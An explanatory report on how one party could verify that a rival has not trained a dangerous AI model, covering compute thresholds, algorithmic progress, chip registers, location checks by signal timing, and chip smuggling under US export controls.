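# Verifying That a Rival Has Not Trained a Dangerous AI Model After One Developer Takes the Lead

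## What must be verified, and the terms needed

Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is following a rule. States have long done this in arms control, and since about 2023 a small research field has studied how they might do it for artificial intelligence. The rule usually limits which AI models a state or company may build. The evidence comes mostly from the computer hardware needed to build them, because hardware is physical and scarce, while a finished model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Most of this research concerns agreements that researchers have drafted but no state has signed.

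A simple case shows what such evidence would have to establish. One developer, which may be a company or a state, has AI systems that are clearly ahead of all others. A rival some distance behind announces that it has trained nothing comparable and will not do so. The leader wants more than the rival's word, and the rival may well want the same assurance about everyone else.

In late 2026, American companies lead in AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 (祁, 2026, *美国大模型为何再度领先？*). Anthropic and OpenAI also have far more powerful models that they haven't released, according to sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). A ranking of public models therefore does not show all the models that exist.

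### Training, chips and units

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers or substantially improves them. Developers usually begin with pre-training on a very large amount of data, then refine the model in post-training. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question.

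MIRI's *Summary* points out that most chips that run AI can also train it (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that favours halting the development of more powerful AI). If a rival says it uses its chips only for inference, verifiers must therefore check how the chips are used as well as how many there are.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the run that produced Grok 4, among the largest publicly known, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which an agreement bans a run or requires it to be monitored. Some proposals also limit how many FLOP per second a group of chips can perform, which caps the speed of a run as well as its size.

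AI chips are processors built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs. Their speeds differ widely, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's rated speed in 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. A chip rated at twice that speed counts as two H100-equivalents. At their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 5×10²⁶ operations. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed, so they take longer or need more chips.

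A common rough conversion in the literature is that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts of electricity. Epoch AI gives nearly the same ratio, about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, for a mixed fleet of Nvidia chips. The ratio depends on the hardware. In the same data, 10,000 actual H100s with their supporting equipment need about 14.5 megawatts, while Nvidia's newer GB200 chips provide the same computing capacity with a little over 8. Cooling adds to these figures. The conversion is therefore useful for estimating the rough scale of a facility's power demand, but not for precise estimates.

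A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents is large by ordinary standards, but in early 2026 it would have held less than 0.1% of the AI chip capacity sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the time, and the total has grown since.

### One claim in three parts

The science does not yet allow verification by inspecting models directly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models, and that current techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything to an outsider. The brief recommends looking at computing power instead. Training a leading model requires a great deal of it, and unlike data or algorithms, the hardware occupies buildings, can be counted, and comes from few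 suppliers.

If chips are what the verifier looks at, the rival's statement that it has trained no dangerous model turns into a set of statements about chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, offer the clearest way to divide them. Their starting principle is that wherever enough computing capacity exists to break an agreement, that capacity must be under control, meaning that inspectors, sensors or technical locks cover it. For a given compute threshold, three things then have to be true:

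- No monitored facility has carried out a prohibited training run.
- Every newly made chip that could contribute to one has gone into a monitored facility.
- No stock of existing chips big enough for a prohibited run sits outside the monitored facilities.

A rival's claim that it has not trained a dangerous model can be false even if everything inspectors find is accurate. Suppose the rival declares eight data centers holding a total of 200,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors live at all eight and correctly conclude that the chips have done only inference. Factory records correctly show that every chip made since the agreement began went to one of the eight. But the rival also owns 30,000 older chips in an undeclared building, and it trains the model there.

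Either of the other two parts of the claim could just as easily be false, which would make the whole claim worthless even if the remaining parts were true. There might be no hidden building, but 30,000 new chips could disappear between the factory and the declared sites. Or the verifier might account for every chip in the country while the rival carries out a prohibited training run at one of the eight data centers, which inspectors mistake for inference.

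Suppose the leader is 99 percent confident that the monitored chips were not misused, 99 percent confident that no new chips leaked, and 60 percent confident that the rival has no hidden capacity. Its confidence in the whole claim can be at most 60 percent, and may be as low as 58 percent. Raising the figure for monitored chips from 99 to 99.9 percent through better inspections would not change that maximum, so more work on a part that is already strong adds almost nothing to the leader's overall confidence.

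Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden capacity to be the weak part of verification, increasingly so as dangerous models need less computing, since small facilities are harder to find than large ones. A regime that cannot find them would cover only the chips its members choose to show. Once the parties reliably track all new chips, however, no one can replenish a hidden stock, so they need to search for one only when the agreement starts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not advise researchers to put all their effort into detection, since progress there may be harder than on the other two problems.

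*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calls the operator of a computing cluster the prover and the auditor the verifier. It separates questions about declared work (is the description correct, and does the work comply with the rules?) from questions about undeclared work and undeclared machines. Its proposed method produces evidence of what a known cluster did, but does not cover machines the verifier doesn't know about.

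Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. A declared site is a data center whose existence and chips the operator has reported to the verifier; any other data center is undeclared. Attestation is technical, usually cryptographic, evidence of what a chip or a training run did. It can be excellent evidence of correctness, but it provides very little evidence of completeness, because an undeclared site produces no attestations to examine.

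Even a full answer on all three parts would leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, and leave open whether consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors could also be used for a violation. A rival can also get a dangerous model without training one, by stealing the leader's weights. Counting the rival's chips does not address theft, which is a security problem.

### What has happened and what will happen

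The rival in the opening case said that it has trained no comparable model and that it will not train one. These claims need different evidence, and the claim about the future is easier to support.

Once monitoring begins, the verifier can watch declared chips. If the subtler methods fail, the parties can use a crude one, which is to switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as the last resort for chips under control, and it seems sound, though expensive. Monitoring gives assurance only while it continues, so the parties can never prove a claim about the future once and for all.

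Switching chips off does not undo a training run that ended before inspectors arrived. The resulting model is a file, perhaps kept on a few storage devices in a safe. The chips that trained it may now be doing permitted work in a declared data center, where an inspector would count the correct number. Inspectors would have to look for evidence of the run in records and in the memories of the people who worked on it. That evidence may be thin, or the rival may have controlled it all along.

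Most proposals are meant to stop the next, more dangerous model, and a regime that starts with a declaration and monitors from then on suits that purpose. But a leader that wants to know whether its lead is real has to find out about models that may already exist, and even a perfect monitoring system installed tomorrow would not reveal them.

Hidden capacity connects the problems of verifying past and future computing. If the verifier discovers an undeclared data center two years into an agreement, it can bring the chips under control at once, which solves the problem for future computing. But it knows no more about what the chips did during those two years than it does about the period before the agreement. Controlling the chips limits what a rival can do with a secret model, since inference needs chips too, but it is not evidence that no such model exists.

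### Enforcement and evaluation are separate tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish three components of an international AI agreement: the rules, the institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and the technical means of checking and securing compliance. Their analysis covers the technical means and ends when someone detects a violation. They leave open what the other parties should then do and whether the prospect of a response would deter anyone. Detection and enforcement overlap somewhat, because some proposed devices would do both, such as a chip that stops working when its licence expires. But an agreement can fail even when verification succeeds, if nobody acts on the findings.

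According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the purposes of verification include deterring violations, detecting them, and letting honest parties demonstrate their compliance. The last purpose matters to a rival that has not trained a dangerous model, because without some means of proof, others cannot tell it apart from a rival that is lying.

Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves. In July 2026, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the most recent leading models. Earlier that year, CAISI compared publicly released models and judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek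 V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the frontier. These results are useful for judging the models tested, but they give no information about any model that Moonshot AI or DeepSeek might have kept back, so the gap between developers may differ from the gap between their released models.

Evaluation also requires some verification, because testers have to know that the model a state hands over is the one it actually uses and not a weaker substitute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats this as a separate goal from locating chips and ruling out large training runs. A verifier does not need to evaluate a model to establish that its training run stayed below a size limit, but will not learn from this whether the model is safe.

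### The cheater the literature assumes

How good the evidence must be depends on who might be cheating. Scher and Thiergart ask readers to imagine the governments of the United States and China, each checking the other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. The suspected cheater is then a state with first-rate technical services and physical possession of the chips. It spends billions of dollars on AI and might spend billions more to defeat the checks. According to Epoch AI's figures, the Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, so at that rate $1 billion would pay for about 20,000 of them.

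Against such an opponent, Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make a violation harder by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. Weaker measures can still help in combination. They also warn that the current practices of AI companies are a poor guide to what a violation would look like. Companies choose their training methods partly to save money, and a state that values secrecy over savings may choose different ones.

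In this scenario, the monitored state cooperates up to a point. It declares sites and lets inspectors in, but the verifier assumes that what it says may be false. Some evidence comes from this cooperation, often through managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect the host's secrets. The rest comes from national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence tools a state uses without the other side's help.

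A company cheating its own government is a much easier case, and MIRI expects some of the proposed tools to be excessive for domestic use. The leader's problem may fall between the two. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong laboratories in China, so "the rival" may be many firms under one government. That government could police them honestly, ignore violations, or help one of them hide. Foreign verifiers would then have to judge the quality of another state's policing as well as the conduct of its firms. Koopmanschap and Barten list this problem among those their analysis does not model.

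## Using training compute as the test of danger

A rule against dangerous AI models needs a test that a verifier can apply. The proposals that give a number apply it to the size of the training run, which their drafters know is at best an indirect measure of danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but they point out that no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, so they settle for computation as "an available proxy".

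Testing a model after training would come too late. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, nobody has found a way for a state to prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Training leaves many copies on many chips, and the weights of the best openly available models take up only about a terabyte. The tests are also weak, since benchmarks often miss important abilities and a developer can withhold its best model. But anyone planning a training run can use the number of chips and the days they will run to estimate its compute beforehand.

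A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons instead of trying to define which tests were dangerous.

### The argument and its premises

The case for a compute threshold has two premises and a conclusion:

- A dangerous model can come only from a training run above a certain size.
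- Verifiers can observe every run of that size.
- Therefore, if they stop or supervise all such runs, nobody will make a dangerous model.

The argument assumes that producing a dangerous model requires a large training run, but not that every large run produces one. Many large runs may produce harmless models, and a limit that bans them blocks harmless work without letting anything dangerous through. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for some of these cases, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The argument fails only if a rival can get a dangerous model from a smaller run, from a run nobody sees, or without doing a run itself.

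There is decent evidence that leading models have needed large training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in compute for the largest runs at about fivefold a year, and developers have paid for that growth because it produces better models. Scher and colleagues observe that smaller models, trained with about 10²² FLOP, have so far appeared harmless. But this evidence describes particular training methods at a particular time, and nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model.

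Verifiers can observe a large training run most easily when it occupies one large building. Outside analysts can usually find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if its owner isn't hiding it. But distributed training can spread a large run over several smaller clusters, and Barnett notes that both leading companies and small groups keep publishing research on doing this efficiently. He suggests that if the technique became good enough to train a dangerous model on many small clusters, an agreement could restrict the memory of unmonitored clusters or reduce the number of chips they may hold.

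### Where the proposals set the limit

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from eight proposals and found that only four included numbers. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The last two columns of the table show how long it would take to reach each ban's limit, on assumptions set out below.

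| Proposal | Banned above (FLOP) | Monitored or licensed from (FLOP) | Time to reach the ban with 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none given | 29 days | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 8 years | 9.5 months |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 8 years | 9.5 months |

The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would have allowed Grok 4, trained with about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, if it had a licence, while the MIRI draft would have banned a run one five-hundredth of that size. The MIRI draft would also have banned DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, while Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals would not have required a licence for it based on its total compute.

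Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit. Nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, so they set the limit below the level where they expected danger, with some room for better training methods. As a result, some existing models already exceed it. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had publicly released the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot stop people from using those models, but it might stop people from making them much more capable, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models.

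### How soon a violation must be noticed

The times in the table assume that each H100 performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. The MIRI draft uses that rated speed, 9.9×10¹⁴ operations per second, to define an H100-equivalent. (Epoch AI's definition uses the 8-bit rating, which is twice as high.) Ten thousand H100s perform 4×10¹⁸ useful operations per second. At that rate, they take 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and almost eight years to perform 10²⁷.

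Suppose inspectors visit a site with 10,000 H100s every three months. Under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the operator could start a prohibited run after one visit and finish well before the next. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the inspectors would visit about thirty times before a run exceeded the limit. They need to catch the run before it finishes because the operator can copy and hide a finished model. A low limit therefore requires nearly continuous monitoring. Occasional inspections can be enough under a high limit, provided no run below the limit is dangerous.

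More chips shorten the time, as the column for 100,000 H100s shows. Some proposals therefore also cap computing speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues would ban computing above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre would ban it above 10²⁰. Even at full rated speed, a cluster at Miotti's cap would need about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at Aguirre's cap would need nearly four months.

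The MIRI draft uses the same reasoning for small clusters. It requires monitoring of any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues priced at around $500,000 in 2025. On the assumptions above, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so someone who stayed within the unmonitored allowance could hardly complete a banned run. They would reach 10²², where monitoring begins, in about 18 days. (Scher and colleagues give one week, which assumes that the chips run at their full rated speed.)

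### The compute needed keeps falling

All these times are for performing a given number of operations. The same number of operations produces a more capable model from year to year, because developers find better algorithms and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although data may account for much of it.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives the most recent overall estimate, which is that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because developers seldom publish how much compute they used, and because models reach top scores on each benchmark too quickly for it to show a long trend.

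Other estimates vary even more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets about sixtyfold by tracking the least compute used so far to reach each level of capability. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold, but it holds the data and model size fixed, which leaves out much of what Epoch AI thinks drives the trend. A verifier needs to know how little compute a rival needs, whatever the reason, so the estimates that include those factors are the relevant ones here.

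If a dangerous capability requires 10²⁷ FLOP today and the requirement falls tenfold a year, it will require 10²⁵ in two years. A cluster of 10,000 chips that would need eight years to do the training today could then do it in 29 days, using a hundredth of the compute allowed under a 10²⁷ limit. The same hundredfold drop would take a little over four years if the requirement fell threefold a year, and a little over one year if it fell sixtyfold. Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed limit will stop covering the danger within a few years.

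Progress may depend on large runs more than these figures imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the adoption of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more in larger runs. In a comparison that Epoch AI takes from the same work, a modern Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times at 3×10¹⁶. If most progress is of this kind, capping the size of runs also limits some of the efficiency gains that would make the cap less effective. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the 88 percent figure depends on extrapolating to runs 100,000 times larger. Gains from better data may also not follow the same pattern.

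### Capability that does not come from a large run

Post-training can make a model much more capable with little computation. Epoch AI's table of earlier estimates includes one from 2023 that a single post-training technique usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. An agreement can count post-training towards the compute limit, as the MIRI draft does, but the total will still understate what the model can do.

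Training compute does not include computation spent on inference. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they work on them for longer before answering. Barnett thinks this may be manageable if reaching a dangerous level takes so much inference that only large, already monitored clusters can supply it. If a little inference is enough, verifiers would have to monitor inference too, which is much harder because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few.

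A rival can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through more than 16 million exchanges. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory, which said that distillation is the core of their development strategy and substantially cuts the time and money they need.

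How much compute distillation saves at the frontier is unclear. Epoch AI cites an early and much smaller case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute. DeepSeek-V3 is more relevant, but the evidence is less clear. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that it took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. The paper credits DeepSeek's algorithms but acknowledges that some people doubt the reported figure. The US agencies say that DeepSeek also used distillation to train V3. Both may have contributed to the savings, but outsiders cannot tell how much each did.

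Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it can bring a rival closer to the leader with little compute but can't by itself put the rival ahead. This makes it a particular problem when one developer is clearly ahead, because the size of the rival's own training runs will then understate how good its models are.

A rival that steals the leader's weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Barnett warns that if those chips fit within the unmonitored allowance, stopping people from using the model could become effectively impossible.

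### Small experiments and the replies to them

If algorithmic progress weakens a limit on computation, one response is to slow that progress, but the limit does little to slow it by itself. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated what hardware the original researchers had needed for each. A cap of 8 H100s would have ruled out only about half of them. The Transformer came from experiments totalling about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with less than a tenth of an H100's computing capacity. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so researchers could do much work of this kind without anyone checking.

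The estimate counts the experiments in published papers but not the failed attempts before them, and it often misses later work confirming that an idea holds up in large models. It also leaves out post-training and everything that companies keep secret. Researchers may also be using more hardware over time. The computing capacity used for the listed innovations roughly doubled each year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if this continued. A cap might then have more effect, although researchers short of chips would probably learn to manage with fewer.

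The best reason to think that small experiments won't be enough is that their results must be confirmed at scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites practitioners who report that many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Anyone trying to push the frontier would have to test which ideas survive, and those tests use enough chips to make the work easier to detect. This argument applies more to a developer trying to move ahead than to a rival trying to catch up. Once the leader has shown that a method works in a large model, and the method becomes public or leaks, the rival can skip most of the testing.

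Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Their draft prohibits work that advances general AI capabilities or undermines verification, and allows monitored training runs to use only methods on an approved list. Scher examines how one state could check that another was enforcing such a ban. He lists 28 possible measures, some not ready for use, including protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and automated code review. He considers a cluster of 8 H100s effectively undetectable, so most of the measures aimed at secret projects are meant to find people rather than machines. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so a government would find it difficult to recruit many of the best of them unnoticed. Scher guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier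 level, but calls the figure speculative.

This approach depends on humans doing the research, but Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than scientists, though monitoring them intrusively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people does.

The remaining option is to lower the limit as methods improve. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body do this at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Monitored training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would help show when to lower the limit, because if models trained with the same amount of compute keep getting better, methods are improving despite the ban.

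As the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, a violation takes fewer chips. If it falls tenfold a year, a month-long run that takes 10,000 chips now will take 1,000 next year and 100 the year after. Koopmanschap and Barten expect verifiers to cope with this at monitored sites and with newly made chips, where they can track each chip, so the reductions would mainly make it harder to find hidden sites. Scher and colleagues add that if the trend continued for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would be sufficient, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible.

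## Tracking where AI chips are

A verifier can account for chips by keeping a register of each one's movements from the factory to a data center, and by checking remotely where each chip is now. The remote checks can catch chips that someone has moved without reporting it, which would make the register out of date. The register gives the verifier a list of the chips that should respond to a remote check, which the verifier needs in order to notice that one is missing.

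### A register from factory to data center

A register would record each chip's unique identifier, such as a serial number, along with its buyer and current location. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors create the entry at the factory and update it as the chip is tested, packaged and installed in a monitored facility. Their proposal would generally prohibit transfers to anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory whose output inspectors cannot track.

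Inspectors could feasibly count new chips because only a handful of companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a replacement factory today, because such plants are too large and complex.

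A manufacturer can count its chips correctly and still be wrong about who is buying them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A register that started at the factory would have included those chips but listed the wrong owner. In November 2026 the US government reimposed rules against such orders at TSMC and Samsung, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

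Chips that are already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. A verifier who knows who owns the chips may still not know which building they are in. Epoch AI had identified facilities holding just 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

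Epoch AI worked from public information. Governments that could demand company records would surely do better, but they would have to do much better, because a violation takes so few chips. Ten thousand H100s, only 0.3 percent of the 3.36 million, could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

A chip may change hands many times between the factory and the data center. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia, others buy from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and the rest buy through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the US Senate a similar account on December 3, 2026, when he explained why the company finds its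 products hard to track. Under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them.

Avellar and Grunewald think that following every chip's full paper trail through this network is unworkable. They would instead have auditors trace a random sample, but they consider even that weak evidence because sellers can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. An international agreement could simplify tracking by requiring every new chip to go straight to a monitored facility, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose.

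Auditors also have to compare the register with the chips themselves. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, inspectors at one site saw non-working replicas carrying the labels and serial numbers of machines that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs, and suggest having a powered-on chip identify itself cryptographically as stronger proof.

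They also describe a cheaper test, which is to ask for some of the chips back. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, would choose serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If 10,000 of 200,000 registered chips had gone elsewhere, 60 random requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The disruption should be small, because data centers already replace chips that fail. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year.

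Return requests work on older chips without special security features, provided the staff who receive the chips can recognise replicas and altered serial numbers. They can't reveal chips that were never in the register. BIS could impose return requests on foreign buyers as a condition of sale, but a rival state would have to agree to them.

### Timing a chip's reply

The most developed remote check comes from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. It relies on a secret key inside each chip and on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations. A check has four steps:

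1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random message, and notes the time.
2. The chip uses its secret key to sign the challenge and sends back the result.
3. The landmark confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and notes when the reply arrived.
4. The verifier converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fiber. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge left, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away through fiber and 1,500 kilometers away by any route. Several landmarks each give a circle of possible locations, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

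The verifier has to choose which of these speeds to assume. Nobody can beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but honest owners may fail to meet it. A chip's reply has to arrive within 10 milliseconds to show that the chip is within 1,000 kilometers if the verifier assumes fiber, but within 6.7 milliseconds if it assumes a vacuum. Internet traffic also rarely takes the shortest route. Brass and Aarne describe a message that travelled 11,050 kilometers from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 kilometers apart. After some trials with real network delays, they thought chips that were close enough might fail the stricter limit more than half the time.

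GPS would be far more precise, but its signals often don't reach inside a data center, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200.

The check also depends on each chip having its own secret key that nobody can extract. Anyone who could copy the key could have another machine answer from the permitted place while the chip was somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue. One solution they discuss is to seal the chip and a small trusted processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure that would destroy the chip if someone tried to get at the key. They estimate this would take one or two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips.

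A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because the operator can always add delay. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. An owner can therefore prove that a chip is outside a forbidden country only by proving that it is close to a landmark elsewhere. This has an advantage for owners who want to protect their secrets, because devices like those described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) could confirm that they are in a permitted area without revealing their location any more precisely.

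Available measurements suggest that timing can place a chip in a region but not in a particular building. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* used 167 landmarks to place an older Nvidia chip, a V100, within 270 kilometers of its declared site, and rejected all 11 decoys. The method placed a newer chip, a B200, to within 44 kilometers. Brass and Aarne cite algorithms with a median error below 10 kilometers, but these need many well-placed landmarks. All these figures are also weak evidence of how accurate timing would be if a chip's owner tried to deceive the verifier.

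An operator can distort the delay in either direction, as Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge, and anyone who gains control of a landmark can falsify the measurement. More landmarks near the places of greatest concern and a register that ties each chip to one site would both make deception harder. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes running the check over a mobile phone network, where the delay is more predictable. In simulation, its method reduced the variation in delay to 2.6 milliseconds. Relaying a signal over 300 kilometers of fiber adds about 3 milliseconds to the round trip, and the simulated system rejected every attempt to relay a signal that far.

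Brass and Aarne expect timing checks to discourage most companies from cheating, and they think adding a register would make large-scale deception impractical for most adversaries other than states. In an international agreement, however, the cheater would be a state, and they say treaty verification would need provably secure software or hardware.

### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

US export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking, and so far they suggest that chips get smuggled when they aren't tracked. In 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. But on December 3, 2026, he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

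Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months. Grunewald told Transformer that the quantities range from a handful of chips to shipments of 10,000. Typically, a company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, sends them on to China, and then disappears. One shipment of 10,000 chips could be enough for the month-long training run described above.

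Chips can be smuggled through sales that look legal. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Other companies shipped it billions of dollars' worth of AI chips without needing a licence, because on paper it was not Chinese. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Senators asked Huang how many chips had gone to the company, a figure that a complete register would have contained, but he gave no number.

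The Chip Security Act, which members of both US parties introduced in May 2025, would make some tracking compulsory. The Commerce Department would have to write rules requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act unanimously in March 2026. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though it had not as of early December.

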